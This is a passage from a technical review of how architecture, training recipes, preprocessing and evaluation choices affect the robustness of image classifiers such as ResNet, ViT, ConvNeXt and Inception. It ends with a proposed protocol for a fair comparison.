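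Vishniakov and colleagues found a clearer difference in their pairs with matched pretraining, where ViT-B/16 relied more on shape than ConvNeXt-B did. They measured this with the shape fraction, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 50 and something else in 20, its accuracy is 30% but its shape fraction is 30/80, or 37.5%.

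The two studies use different metrics and ViT weights, so their results don't contradict each other. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolution biases models towards texture because it works on small neighbourhoods. But CLIP training raised the shape fraction of the two designs by 7 and 12 points, leaving only a marginal gap between them. Even the CLIP-trained ViT chose the shape only 46.4% of the time. In a 2023 study that Vishniakov and colleagues cite, a ViT with 22 billion parameters reached 87%, which suggests that scale can matter much more than the choice between these two designs.

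Each of the four networks tested had its highest error, relative to its overall error, on photographs with unusual texture. The photographs came from ImageNet-X, in which people have labelled how each one differs from a typical picture of its class.

It is harder to show that a preference for shape causes robustness. Training on stylised photographs lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but it also gave the network more varied images, which could have helped by itself. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in which several assumptions linking such biases to robustness did not hold. The evidence for the texture explanation is still mostly correlational.

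### Backgrounds and easy cues

A network can also use a cue outside the object, such as the background. Pinto and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from a picture of the same class in one version and from a picture of a random class in another. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

ConvNeXt-B has a gap of 3.5 points, slightly smaller than those of ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, so a network can rely less on backgrounds without using attention. BiT-50 has a gap of 7.0 points. Widening it to three times as many channels cuts the gap to 4.9, which suggests that size explains part of the difference between small ResNets and the newer networks.

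The gap doesn't capture all the accuracy lost when objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. When the new background comes from the same class, BiT-50's accuracy falls from 94.6% on the original pictures to 83.2%, while ConvNeXt-B's falls only from 98.0% to 94.0%. A misleading background can't explain that loss, but the visible edges of the pasted object might, and they would affect each network differently.

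The last two columns of the table come from a test of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn an easy cue and ignore a harder one. Each picture joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned each network on these pictures for three epochs, then randomised one half at a time.

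With random vehicles and the correct digits, every network except ViT-L/16 stayed above 99% accuracy. With random digits and the correct vehicles, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The networks had learned the digit and practically ignored the vehicle. ViT's access to the whole image didn't make it use both cues, although ViT-L/16 showed a faint sign of using the vehicle, with 52.8% accuracy when the digits were random.

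Changing one half of the picture while keeping the other is a proper intervention on the cue. However, the test is too easy to separate the families, because the digit alone gives perfect accuracy and nearly all the scores are at the two extremes. A network that ignored the vehicle here might still learn to use a second cue in a task where the first sometimes fails.

### Patches, kernels and fewer layers

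The strongest evidence about architecture comes from changing a convolutional network one part at a time. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) started with ResNets that had depthwise filters and used about as much computation as DeiT-S. They tried three changes: a patchify stem, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They trained nearly all their small networks on ImageNet-1K with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe.

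The table follows the design whose blocks are most like ConvNeXt's. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs with replaced textures. The ImageNet-C column seems to give plain error rather than mCE, because ConvNeXt-T scores 41.6% here but had an mCE of 53.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests. mCE is calculated by dividing by AlexNet's error, which accounts for a difference of about that size.

| Network | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
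|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 9.9 |
| Starting design | 79.7 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 12.9 |
| With 4-pixel patches | 80.0 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
| With 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 31.4 | 15.7 |
| With 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| With one activation and one normalisation layer per block | 80.5 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 14.3 |
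| Fewer layers and 11 by 11 filters | 81.4 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 15.8 |
| Fewer layers and 16-pixel patches | 79.1 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 33.8 | 18.6 |
| All three changes | 79.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 20.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.4 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 33.9 | 18.9 |

With all three changes, the convolutional network beats DeiT-S on all four shifted sets without attention, as do the other three block designs that Wang and colleagues tried. They trained each finished design three times, and the standard deviation of ImageNet-C error was 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the large gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

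The 16-pixel stem gives the largest gain on corruptions, lowering ImageNet-C error by 4.0 to 5.8 points across the four block designs, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The 4-pixel stem, the size ConvNeXt uses, raises ImageNet-C error by about a point in three of the four designs.

Changing the patch size also changed other parts of the network. With 16-pixel patches, the grid starts at 14 by 14 instead of 56 by 56, and Wang and colleagues added blocks later in the network to keep computation equal. They also tested a convolutional stem in place of the patches, which helps separate these effects because the stem reaches the same small grid through four layers of overlapping filters. With this stem, the design above had a Stylized-ImageNet accuracy of 16.6%, almost as high as with 16-pixel patches, but its ImageNet-C error was 48.4%, no better than at the start.

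The results were similar for the other block designs. The small early grid, or the extra blocks, seems to help with unfamiliar textures, while most of the gain on corruptions requires separate patches. This may be because a linear map over a 16 by 16 square can average out noise before any activation function distorts it, though the experiment didn't test this. The advantage of patches doesn't carry over to adversarial training, where Singh and colleagues found that a convolutional stem worked better.

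Removing activation and normalisation layers helps most on drawings and other renditions. In the design above, it adds 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and lowers ImageNet-C error by 2.9. Clean accuracy depends heavily on which layers remain. It was 80.1% when each block kept only its second activation layer, but 67.8% when it kept only the first. Wang and colleagues chose the best positions by comparing results, apparently on the same test sets, so these gains may be slightly too high. Two rows of their normalisation results are also identical for different block designs, which looks like a copying error, but the table above uses neither row.

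Larger filters have a less consistent effect. Robustness generally rose as the filters grew, then levelled off. Once activation and normalisation layers had been removed, enlarging the filters to 11 by 11 lowered ImageNet-C error by 2.1 to 4.1 points in three designs. In networks that also had 16-pixel patches, larger filters changed ImageNet-C error by less than a point and increased it in two of the four designs, but they still raised Stylized-ImageNet scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Large filters and large patches may provide some of the same benefit, since both combine information from a wide area.

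These results suggest that ConvNeXt-T does well on corruptions and drawings because it has wide filters and few activation and normalisation layers. Its 4-pixel patchify stem probably contributes little, since the experimental network with the other two features and no patchify stem gets similar scores. DeiT-S may owe much of its corruption robustness to its 16-pixel patches, since Swin-T also uses attention, but with 4-pixel patches, and its ImageNet-C error is 5.6 points higher.

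ImageNet-A is the main exception. At 224 pixels, DeiT-S scores 19.9% on it, while the four modified ResNets score between 11.8% and 14.0%. At 320 pixels, the gap is smaller, with DeiT-S at 23.6% and the ResNets between 19.0% and 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. The dataset's bias against ResNet-50 could also put other ResNets at a disadvantage.

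An experiment with teacher networks also supports the view that design affects robustness. Training the depthwise ResNet to imitate DeiT-S left its ImageNet-C error at 50.8%, slightly worse than the 50.1% without a teacher. The modified version reached 41.2% with the same teacher. Without the modifications, imitating DeiT-S didn't make the ResNet more robust to corruptions, even though imitating a convolutional network seems to have changed DeiT-S's response to phase attacks.

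### Stable and unstable channels

Two channels in the same layer can respond very differently to a corruption. Yang and colleagues measured this in a ResNet-18 by dividing the change in each channel's output by the change in the image. They called a channel robust if this ratio stayed below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust channels fell steadily from the early layers to the deep ones.

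To test whether the stable channels matter, they then ranked the channels of the first stage by stability, set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero, and retrained only a final linear layer on clean images. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption, and the result held across 15 corruption types. This experiment changes the network directly, so it is better evidence than the decline with depth. However, it measures the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, which can be small simply because clean accuracy is low.

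Yang and colleagues used the finding to design a training method that selects stable filters and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or rearranged copies. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe from 66.5% to 61.5%, and of ConvNeXt-B from 53.6% to 50.7%. Each network lost about one point of clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B's starting mCE is nearly seven points higher than the one Liu and colleagues reported, so only the change is informative. Both designs evidently contain unstable channels, and ConvNeXt's wider filters and fewer activation layers don't remove them.

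### What could explain Inception's results

None of these experiments changes Inception's design, so any explanation of its results must be inferred from other networks. Inception-v3 has overlapping filters in its stem, and batch normalisation and ReLU after each convolution. If Wang and colleagues' results apply to it, these features should make it behave more like ResNet than like ConvNeXt. As predicted, it is close to ResNet on Taori and colleagues' accuracy line for new photographs. Its 1 by 7 and 7 by 1 filters cover a wider area than ResNet's, which might make it slightly more robust.

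Inception-v3 seems to handle noise better than ResNet-50. Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception-v3 was 36.6% accurate on the stored images with Gaussian noise, compared with about 29% for Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, although the two designs usually have similar clean accuracy. The parallel filter sizes could be responsible, but so could label smoothing or the 299-pixel input. An object covers 1.8 times as many pixels at 299 as at 224, so if the noise is independent at each pixel, averaging over the object leaves about 25% less of it. Training both models with the same recipe at both resolutions would show whether the Inception modules themselves make any difference.

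## Why fair comparisons are hard, and how to set one up

Two 2021 studies trained different architectures with the same recipe to isolate the effect of architecture on robustness, but they reached different conclusions. Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S more accurate than ResNet-50 on shifted images and about equally robust to attack. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) found that convolutional networks did better on corruptions and other natural disturbances, while transformers did better under attack.

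### Two ways to align training

Tang and colleagues trained 49 published designs on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs, all with random crops, flips and colour changes. They left out RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix because earlier comparisons had often used such augmentations for ViTs but not for convolutional networks. They still used different optimisers, SGD for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers, because transformers fail to train with SGD.

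Bai and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, but they kept all three augmentations for DeiT-S, since it overfits without them. They then moved ResNet-50's recipe closer to DeiT-S's. They therefore aligned the families on a recipe that suits a transformer, whereas the other team used one that suits ResNet.

The 2021 papers by Bai and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues both label their ImageNet-C results mCE, which divides a network's errors by AlexNet's. Both almost certainly report plain error, without that division. ResNet-50's usual mCE is 76.7%, but Bai and colleagues report 57.9, and the score in Tang and colleagues' paper implies 58.6. These are closer to ResNet-50's plain error, which is about 61% by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures. Hesse and colleagues' results also give 61%, since their ResNet-50 has 76% clean accuracy and keeps 51% of it on corrupted images.

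DeiT-S's 48.0 is a plain average error, so it can't be compared directly with ConvNeXt-T's mCE of 53.2%. AlexNet's plain error averages 78.9%, which puts DeiT-S's mCE at roughly 61%, worse than ConvNeXt-T's.

The table puts the two studies on the plain-error scale. None of these networks had pretraining.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Study | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
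|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | Tang and colleagues | Light augmentation | 76.3 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | Bai and colleagues | Light augmentation | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | Tang and colleagues | Light augmentation | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | Tang and colleagues | DeiT's recipe | 75.1 | 58.5 |
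| DeiT-S | 22 | Bai and colleagues | DeiT's recipe, shortened | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The results for the two ResNet-50s with light augmentation differ by at most a point, so the disagreement comes from the transformers. With light augmentation, ViT-B/16 scored almost ten points below ResNet-50 on clean images. DeiT's recipe cut its corruption error by 11.5 points, enough to match ResNet-50.

The recipe doesn't explain everything, since DeiT-S has a quarter of ViT-B/16's parameters and a similar recipe, yet its error is 10.5 points lower. Neither paper explains why. ViT-B/16 reaches 81.8% clean accuracy with the full DeiT recipe, so Tang and colleagues' version, at 75.1%, was probably far from its best.

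Smaller changes to training can also greatly affect ViT-B/16's corruption error. Tang and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered it by more than ten points. ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered it by 20 points, compared with 1.3 points for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's error is about 11 points lower than ViT-B/16's without pretraining, but 7.5 points higher when both are pretrained. Their conclusion that convolutional networks handle natural disturbances better therefore applies to one training recipe without pretraining.

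### The disagreement about attacks

The two teams' results under attack are easier to reconcile because they measure different things. The tie that Bai and colleagues found was between adversarially trained networks. Among ordinarily trained networks, DeiT-S led slightly at an attack budget of about a quarter of a grey level.

Tang and colleagues compared ordinarily trained networks, using a budget of half a grey level for their main results. At that budget, 22.3% of ViT-B/16's correct answers stayed correct under every attack, but at two grey levels less than 0.1% did. In both studies, the advantage of ordinarily trained transformers matters only for tiny perturbations.

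Even that advantage depends on the type of attack and its strength. Tang and colleagues found that ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM, a much weaker attack. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt to perturbations of half a grey level but less robust to perturbations of two.

Their score also needs converting before it can be compared with robust accuracy, because it is a percentage of only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% with a clean accuracy of 66.7%, so it classified 14.9% of all images correctly under attack. A network with 76.3% clean accuracy would need a score of only 19.5% to match that.

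### How much of the corruption gap is architecture?

Bai and colleagues varied ResNet-50's recipe and tested each version on three shifted sets.

| Network and recipe | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| With a cosine schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| With a cosine schedule and AdamW | 76.4 | 59.3 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
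| DeiT-S's recipe (cosine, AdamW, all three augmentations) | 76.3 | 55.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Cosine, SGD, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Cosine, SGD, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Cosine, SGD, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

With its original training recipe, ResNet-50 trails DeiT-S by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C. How much of that gap is due to architecture depends on which comparison is considered fair. If both networks should use DeiT-S's recipe, the gap is 7.6 points, and architecture accounts for 77% of the original difference. If each network should use the recipe that suits it, the gap is 4.3 points, and architecture accounts for 43%.

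The transformer's lead survives every training recipe that Bai and colleagues tried, but the best recipe closes more than half of the gap on corruptions. Training therefore matters more than they suggest when they conclude that architecture is the key to the lead and that training has only subtle effects.

The 4.3-point figure could be off in either direction. The team chose ResNet-50's best recipe by its scores on the shifted test sets, which slightly favours ResNet-50, and did not run a similar search for DeiT-S. But the search left out recipes with a single augmentation, so a better ResNet-50 recipe may exist.

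The best training recipe also depends on the disturbance. For ResNet-50, RandAugment with CutMix worked best under texture patches but was four points worse than RandAugment with Mixup on corruptions. Choosing one "best" ResNet-50 therefore means deciding which disturbance matters most.

Any difference that remains after matching the training recipes comes from the whole design, of which attention is only one part. When Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S, its corruption error was 54.2%, still much closer to an ordinary ResNet-50's than to DeiT-S's. They took this as evidence that self-attention improves robustness. But Wang, Bai and colleagues later modified ResNets to beat DeiT-S on corruptions without using self-attention.

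### Matched recipes or best recipes

Pinto and colleagues object to matching training recipes at all. They argue that cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation made it underperform, so the comparison is little help in choosing a network. They instead compared published networks trained with their standard recipes.

Bai and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by repeating their test with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe.

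| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.9 | 42.8 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 65 | 82.1 | 40.8 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 81.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

With the longer schedule, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 7.5 points on corruptions, almost the same as after 100 epochs with DeiT-S's recipe. The shorter training therefore didn't create the transformer's lead, although it left both networks' errors about five points higher.

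Comparing each family at its best has a weakness too, because nobody knows when a network has reached its best. The ViT-B/16 in Pinto and colleagues' main comparison has 78.0% clean accuracy, while other weights with the same architecture and pretraining data reach 85.5%. A family's best result depends partly on how much effort researchers have spent tuning it, and they have had five more years to tune ResNet than ViT.

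An engineer choosing between downloadable networks needs to compare the best available weights for each, while a researcher who wants to know whether attention causes robustness needs to train the networks with the same recipe. Preferably, the researcher would repeat the comparison with other recipes, because a recipe can suit one design better than the other.

A study that calls its setup "unified" may not have matched training either. Rahman and Lee describe a unified setup for 58 networks, but they trained only four of the 29 convolutional ones and used published weights for the other 25.

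### Parameters, computation and clean accuracy

Researchers usually match networks by parameter count, which Pinto and colleagues consider misleading. The largest BiT they tested has 936 million parameters but is only 0.3 points more accurate on clean images than a version with 232 million. ConvNeXt-B is more accurate than both with 88 million. Two complexity measures calculated from the networks' weights were no better for comparing families. Without pretraining, one of them changed from 0.04 to −315 for Swin-B but barely changed for ConvNeXt-B.

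Hesse and colleagues defend parameter count as a practical guide. Across their 326 networks, which vary widely in size, it had a rank correlation above 0.85 with both memory use and the number of operations. That supports using it in a broad survey, but two models with similar parameter counts can still differ greatly in computation. ViT-L/16, for example, needs four times as much as ViT-L/32.

Hesse and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers of matched size, but they excluded convolutional designs from before 2020. The transformers' lead in that comparison therefore doesn't apply to Inception-v3 or the original ResNet design. The team also advised caution because they could not control for the other differences between the networks.

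Matching two networks on one property often leaves them different on another. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are about the same size, but at 300 epochs DeiT-S is 1.8 points more accurate on clean images, and Bai and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair for that reason. ResNet-101 has nearly the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S, and using it instead of ResNet-50 shrinks the corruption gap from 7.5 points to 3.0. But ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S. A paper should therefore report both comparisons, one matched for size and one for accuracy.

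### Resolution and pretraining

Larger images require more computation without adding parameters. A convolutional network performs 2.9 times as many operations on an image 384 pixels a side as on one 224 pixels a side, because it applies each filter at proportionally more positions.

Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B on shifted images, changing pretraining and resolution one at a time. Liu, Mao and colleagues had not reported such a comparison.

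| ConvNeXt-B | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, 224 pixels | 83.7 | 35.8 | 51.7 | 38.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224 pixels | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384 pixels | 86.5 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 50.3 |

Pretraining adds 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, and higher resolution adds another 10.6. On renditions and sketches, nearly all of the gain comes from pretraining, and higher resolution adds less than two points. This difference makes sense if ImageNet-A has many small objects, as Wang, Bai and colleagues suspected, while most drawings fill the picture.

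Higher resolution can lower accuracy on some test sets. At 384 pixels, ViT-B/16 gained ten points on ImageNet-A but lost 2.5 on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. A table that mixes 224-pixel and 384-pixel networks can therefore favour either family, depending on the test set.

### Preprocessing

Before a test photograph reaches a network, a program opens the file, resizes the image, crops it and rescales the colour values. The usual procedure resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, about 77% of the area. Pinto and colleagues used this procedure for all networks in their main results because they worried that choosing a separate procedure for each network would amount to tuning on the test set. They then repeated the tests with the settings that timm, a library of published networks, recommends for each one. Every network in the table was pretrained on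 ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean, common settings (%) | Clean, own settings (%) | ImageNet-A, common settings (%) | ImageNet-A, own settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | 25 | 74.03 | 80.05 | 10.97 | 26.89 |
| BiT-152, four times as wide | 936 | 78.16 | 84.49 | 30.84 | 58.52 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.53 | 85.53 | 52.63 | 52.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.01 | 77.85 | 24.17 | 23.31 |
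| Swin-B | 87 | 84.71 | 84.81 | 49.72 | 49.88 |

The common settings lowered clean accuracy by six points for both BiT networks and barely lowered it for the others. On ImageNet-A, with the same weights in both tests, ViT-B/16 beat BiT-50 by 13 points under the common settings but lost by 3.6 points when each network used its own settings. The paper's text gives BiT-50's improved ImageNet-A score as 38.98%, but that is its ImageNet-R score.

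The same problem may affect other studies. BiT-50 had 73.6% clean accuracy in Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues' ImageNet-C survey, close to its score here with the common settings, but 80.4% in Taori and colleagues' testbed. The survey's mCE for BiT-50 is therefore probably too high.

Using the settings published with a network's weights isn't tuning on the test set if the tester fixes them in advance. A clean accuracy several points below the published figure suggests that the settings are wrong.

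Even the software used to decode and resize images affects measured accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested their networks with three image decoders and seven resizing methods. Across the combinations, ViT-B/16's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, or 0.41 when the network was trained with DeiT's recipe. A one-point difference between papers could come from decoding and resizing alone.

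### Attack budgets on different scales

Colour rescaling can also change an attack's strength by accident. Many Inception and ViT weights expect values from −1 to 1, which the program calculates from the usual 0 to 1 scale as

z = 2x − 1

A change of 4/255 in x becomes a change of 8/255 in z. If a tester runs the attack on z but leaves the budget at 4/255, the attacker can change each colour value by at most two intensity levels instead of four, and the network looks more robust than it is.

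The error doesn't cancel out when families are compared, because its size depends on how each network's inputs are scaled. ResNet and ConvNeXt models usually take inputs with the channel's mean subtracted and the result divided by the channel's standard deviation, about 0.225. A budget of 4/255 on that scale allows a change of only 4 × 0.225 = 0.9 grey levels, compared with 2 grey levels on a −1 to 1 scale. The remedy is to attack the image on the 0 to 1 scale and treat the rescaling as the network's first layer.

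Image size creates a less obvious mismatch. If every colour value changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is ε√n, where n is the number of values. With a budget of 4/255, this gives

224 pixels: (4/255) × √150,528 = 6.1

299 pixels: (4/255) × √268,203 = 8.1

If the limit on the change to each pixel value is the same, an attacker can make a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm 1.33 times as large on Inception-v3 at its usual 299 pixels as on ResNet-50 at 224. Fixing the ℓ2 norm has the opposite effect, because a limit of 2 lets the attacker change every value by 1.3 grey levels at 224 pixels but only 1.0 at 299.

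Results for EfficientNet, a convolutional family whose larger members take larger images, fit this arithmetic. Tang and colleagues found that the larger members were less robust to ℓ∞ attacks but more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They also have more layers and channels, so image size may not be the only cause. In a more controlled test, the team varied only the input size of 150 networks, and robustness fell as the images grew.

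A tester can avoid the problem by letting the attacker change a 224-pixel image and calculating gradients through the enlargement to 299 pixels. The attacker can then choose from the same set of images for every network.

Reporting mistakes can distort a comparison more than either of these effects. Tang and colleagues' main text gives ℓ1 budgets of 0.5, 2 and 8, while their appendix gives 100, 400 and 1,600. The appendix lists 0.5, 2 and 8 as the ℓ2 budgets, so the main text probably mislabels ℓ2 budgets as ℓ1. Anyone repeating the ℓ1 attack from the main text would use a budget 200 times too small.

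### Random seeds and test samples

Two runs of the same training recipe give different scores because each starts from random weights and shuffles the images randomly. Bai and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between runs. In Wang, Bai and colleagues' tests, the most variable network had a standard deviation of 0.6 points in ImageNet-C error. If Bai and colleagues' runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85 points.

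By that standard, the 4.3-point gap between DeiT-S and the best ResNet-50 is about five standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point gain from the cosine schedule could easily be due to chance.

The number of test images also limits the precision of a comparison. For a network with 50% robust accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points with 1,000 images, ±1.4 with 5,000 and ±0.4 with 50,000. Testing both networks on the same images narrows the interval for their difference, because most images are easy for both or hard for both. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of 1,000 images, that interval is about ±2 points, compared with ±4.4 when each network is tested on a separate sample.

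### A protocol for the four families

No published study has given Inception, ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt matched training and then tested them on all the disturbances and their combinations. The design below would do so at a scale a university lab could consider.

**Networks.** The main four are Inception-v3, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-T, all with between 22 and 29 million parameters. A fifth, the small ConvNeXt with ViT's layout, is a control for attention because it differs from ViT-S mainly in how its blocks combine information from different positions.

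All five models train on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels. At that size Inception-v3 needs only about 2.7 billion multiply-adds, compared with 4.8 billion at 299, so the team should also train a 299-pixel version to match the other models in computation.

**Recipes.** The team trains each network with three recipes: light augmentation for 100 epochs, DeiT's full recipe for 300 epochs, and the best recipe from a search that gives every network the same number of trials. The team chooses that best recipe on 50,000 images held back from the training set, using the four tuning corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply, and looks at the test sets only after the search ends. A fourth version adds adversarial training at 4/255, starting from ordinarily trained weights. Training four versions of five networks with three seeds each takes 60 final runs, and the larger Inception adds 12.

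**Disturbances.** The team first tests each disturbance alone, then in combination.

| Disturbance | Setting |
|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, computed in memory from the same 224-pixel images |
| Natural shift | ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch; ImageNet-A reported separately, because its creators selected it against ResNet-50 |
| Spatial distortion | Realistic shifts of up to nine pixels, and a grid search over rotations |
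| Adversarial perturbation | AutoAttack at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and a patch optimised separately against each network |
| Corruption and attack | Noise, blur and fog, each before and after the attack; attacks made before the noise average over 20 noise samples |
| Attack and shift | A perturbed image moved by one to nine pixels, with and without an attacker who prepares for the move |

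The combined tests need an attack budget that leaves room for accuracy to fall. At 4/255, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy is already zero, so adding noise can't lower it further. A budget of 0.5/255 or less suits those networks, and 4/255 suits adversarially trained ones.

**Metrics and intervals.** The team reports accuracy for every corruption and attack budget as its main measure, and adds mean corruption error (mCE) and the share of clean accuracy retained. When it combines two disturbances, it reports accuracy on unaltered images, under each disturbance alone and under both. Readers can then check for an interaction by comparing the combined result with the sum of the separate losses or the product of the retained shares. Resampling both the images and the training runs gives an interval that covers the variation from each. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation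 of 0.6 points, three seeds per network can establish a difference of about 1.4 points, and five seeds a difference of about 0.9.

**Permitted claims.** The team should write down in advance what each result would mean.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T beats ResNet-50 with all three recipes | ConvNeXt's design as a whole is more robust to that disturbance at this size |
| ConvNeXt-T wins only when each network has its best recipe | ConvNeXt-T is the better network to use, but the cause could be its recipe |
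| The ranking changes with the recipe | Neither design is more robust in general |
| ViT-S beats the ConvNeXt with ViT's layout with all three recipes | Self-attention probably helps against that disturbance |
| A lead disappears among networks with equal clean accuracy | The leading network is more accurate in general, with no extra robustness |
| Inception-v3 beats ResNet-50 at 299 pixels but not at 224 | Resolution or computation explains the lead, rather than Inception's modules |
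| Accuracy under noise and attack is lower than both predictions | The two disturbances interact |
| Both networks score zero | The budget was too large to compare them |

These claims would apply to small networks trained on 1.28 million images. ViT-B/16 gained 20 points on ImageNet-C from pretraining while ResNet-50 gained 1.3, so a ranking from this experiment might not hold for pretrained networks. To find out, the team would have to pretrain all five networks on the same larger dataset and repeat the tests.
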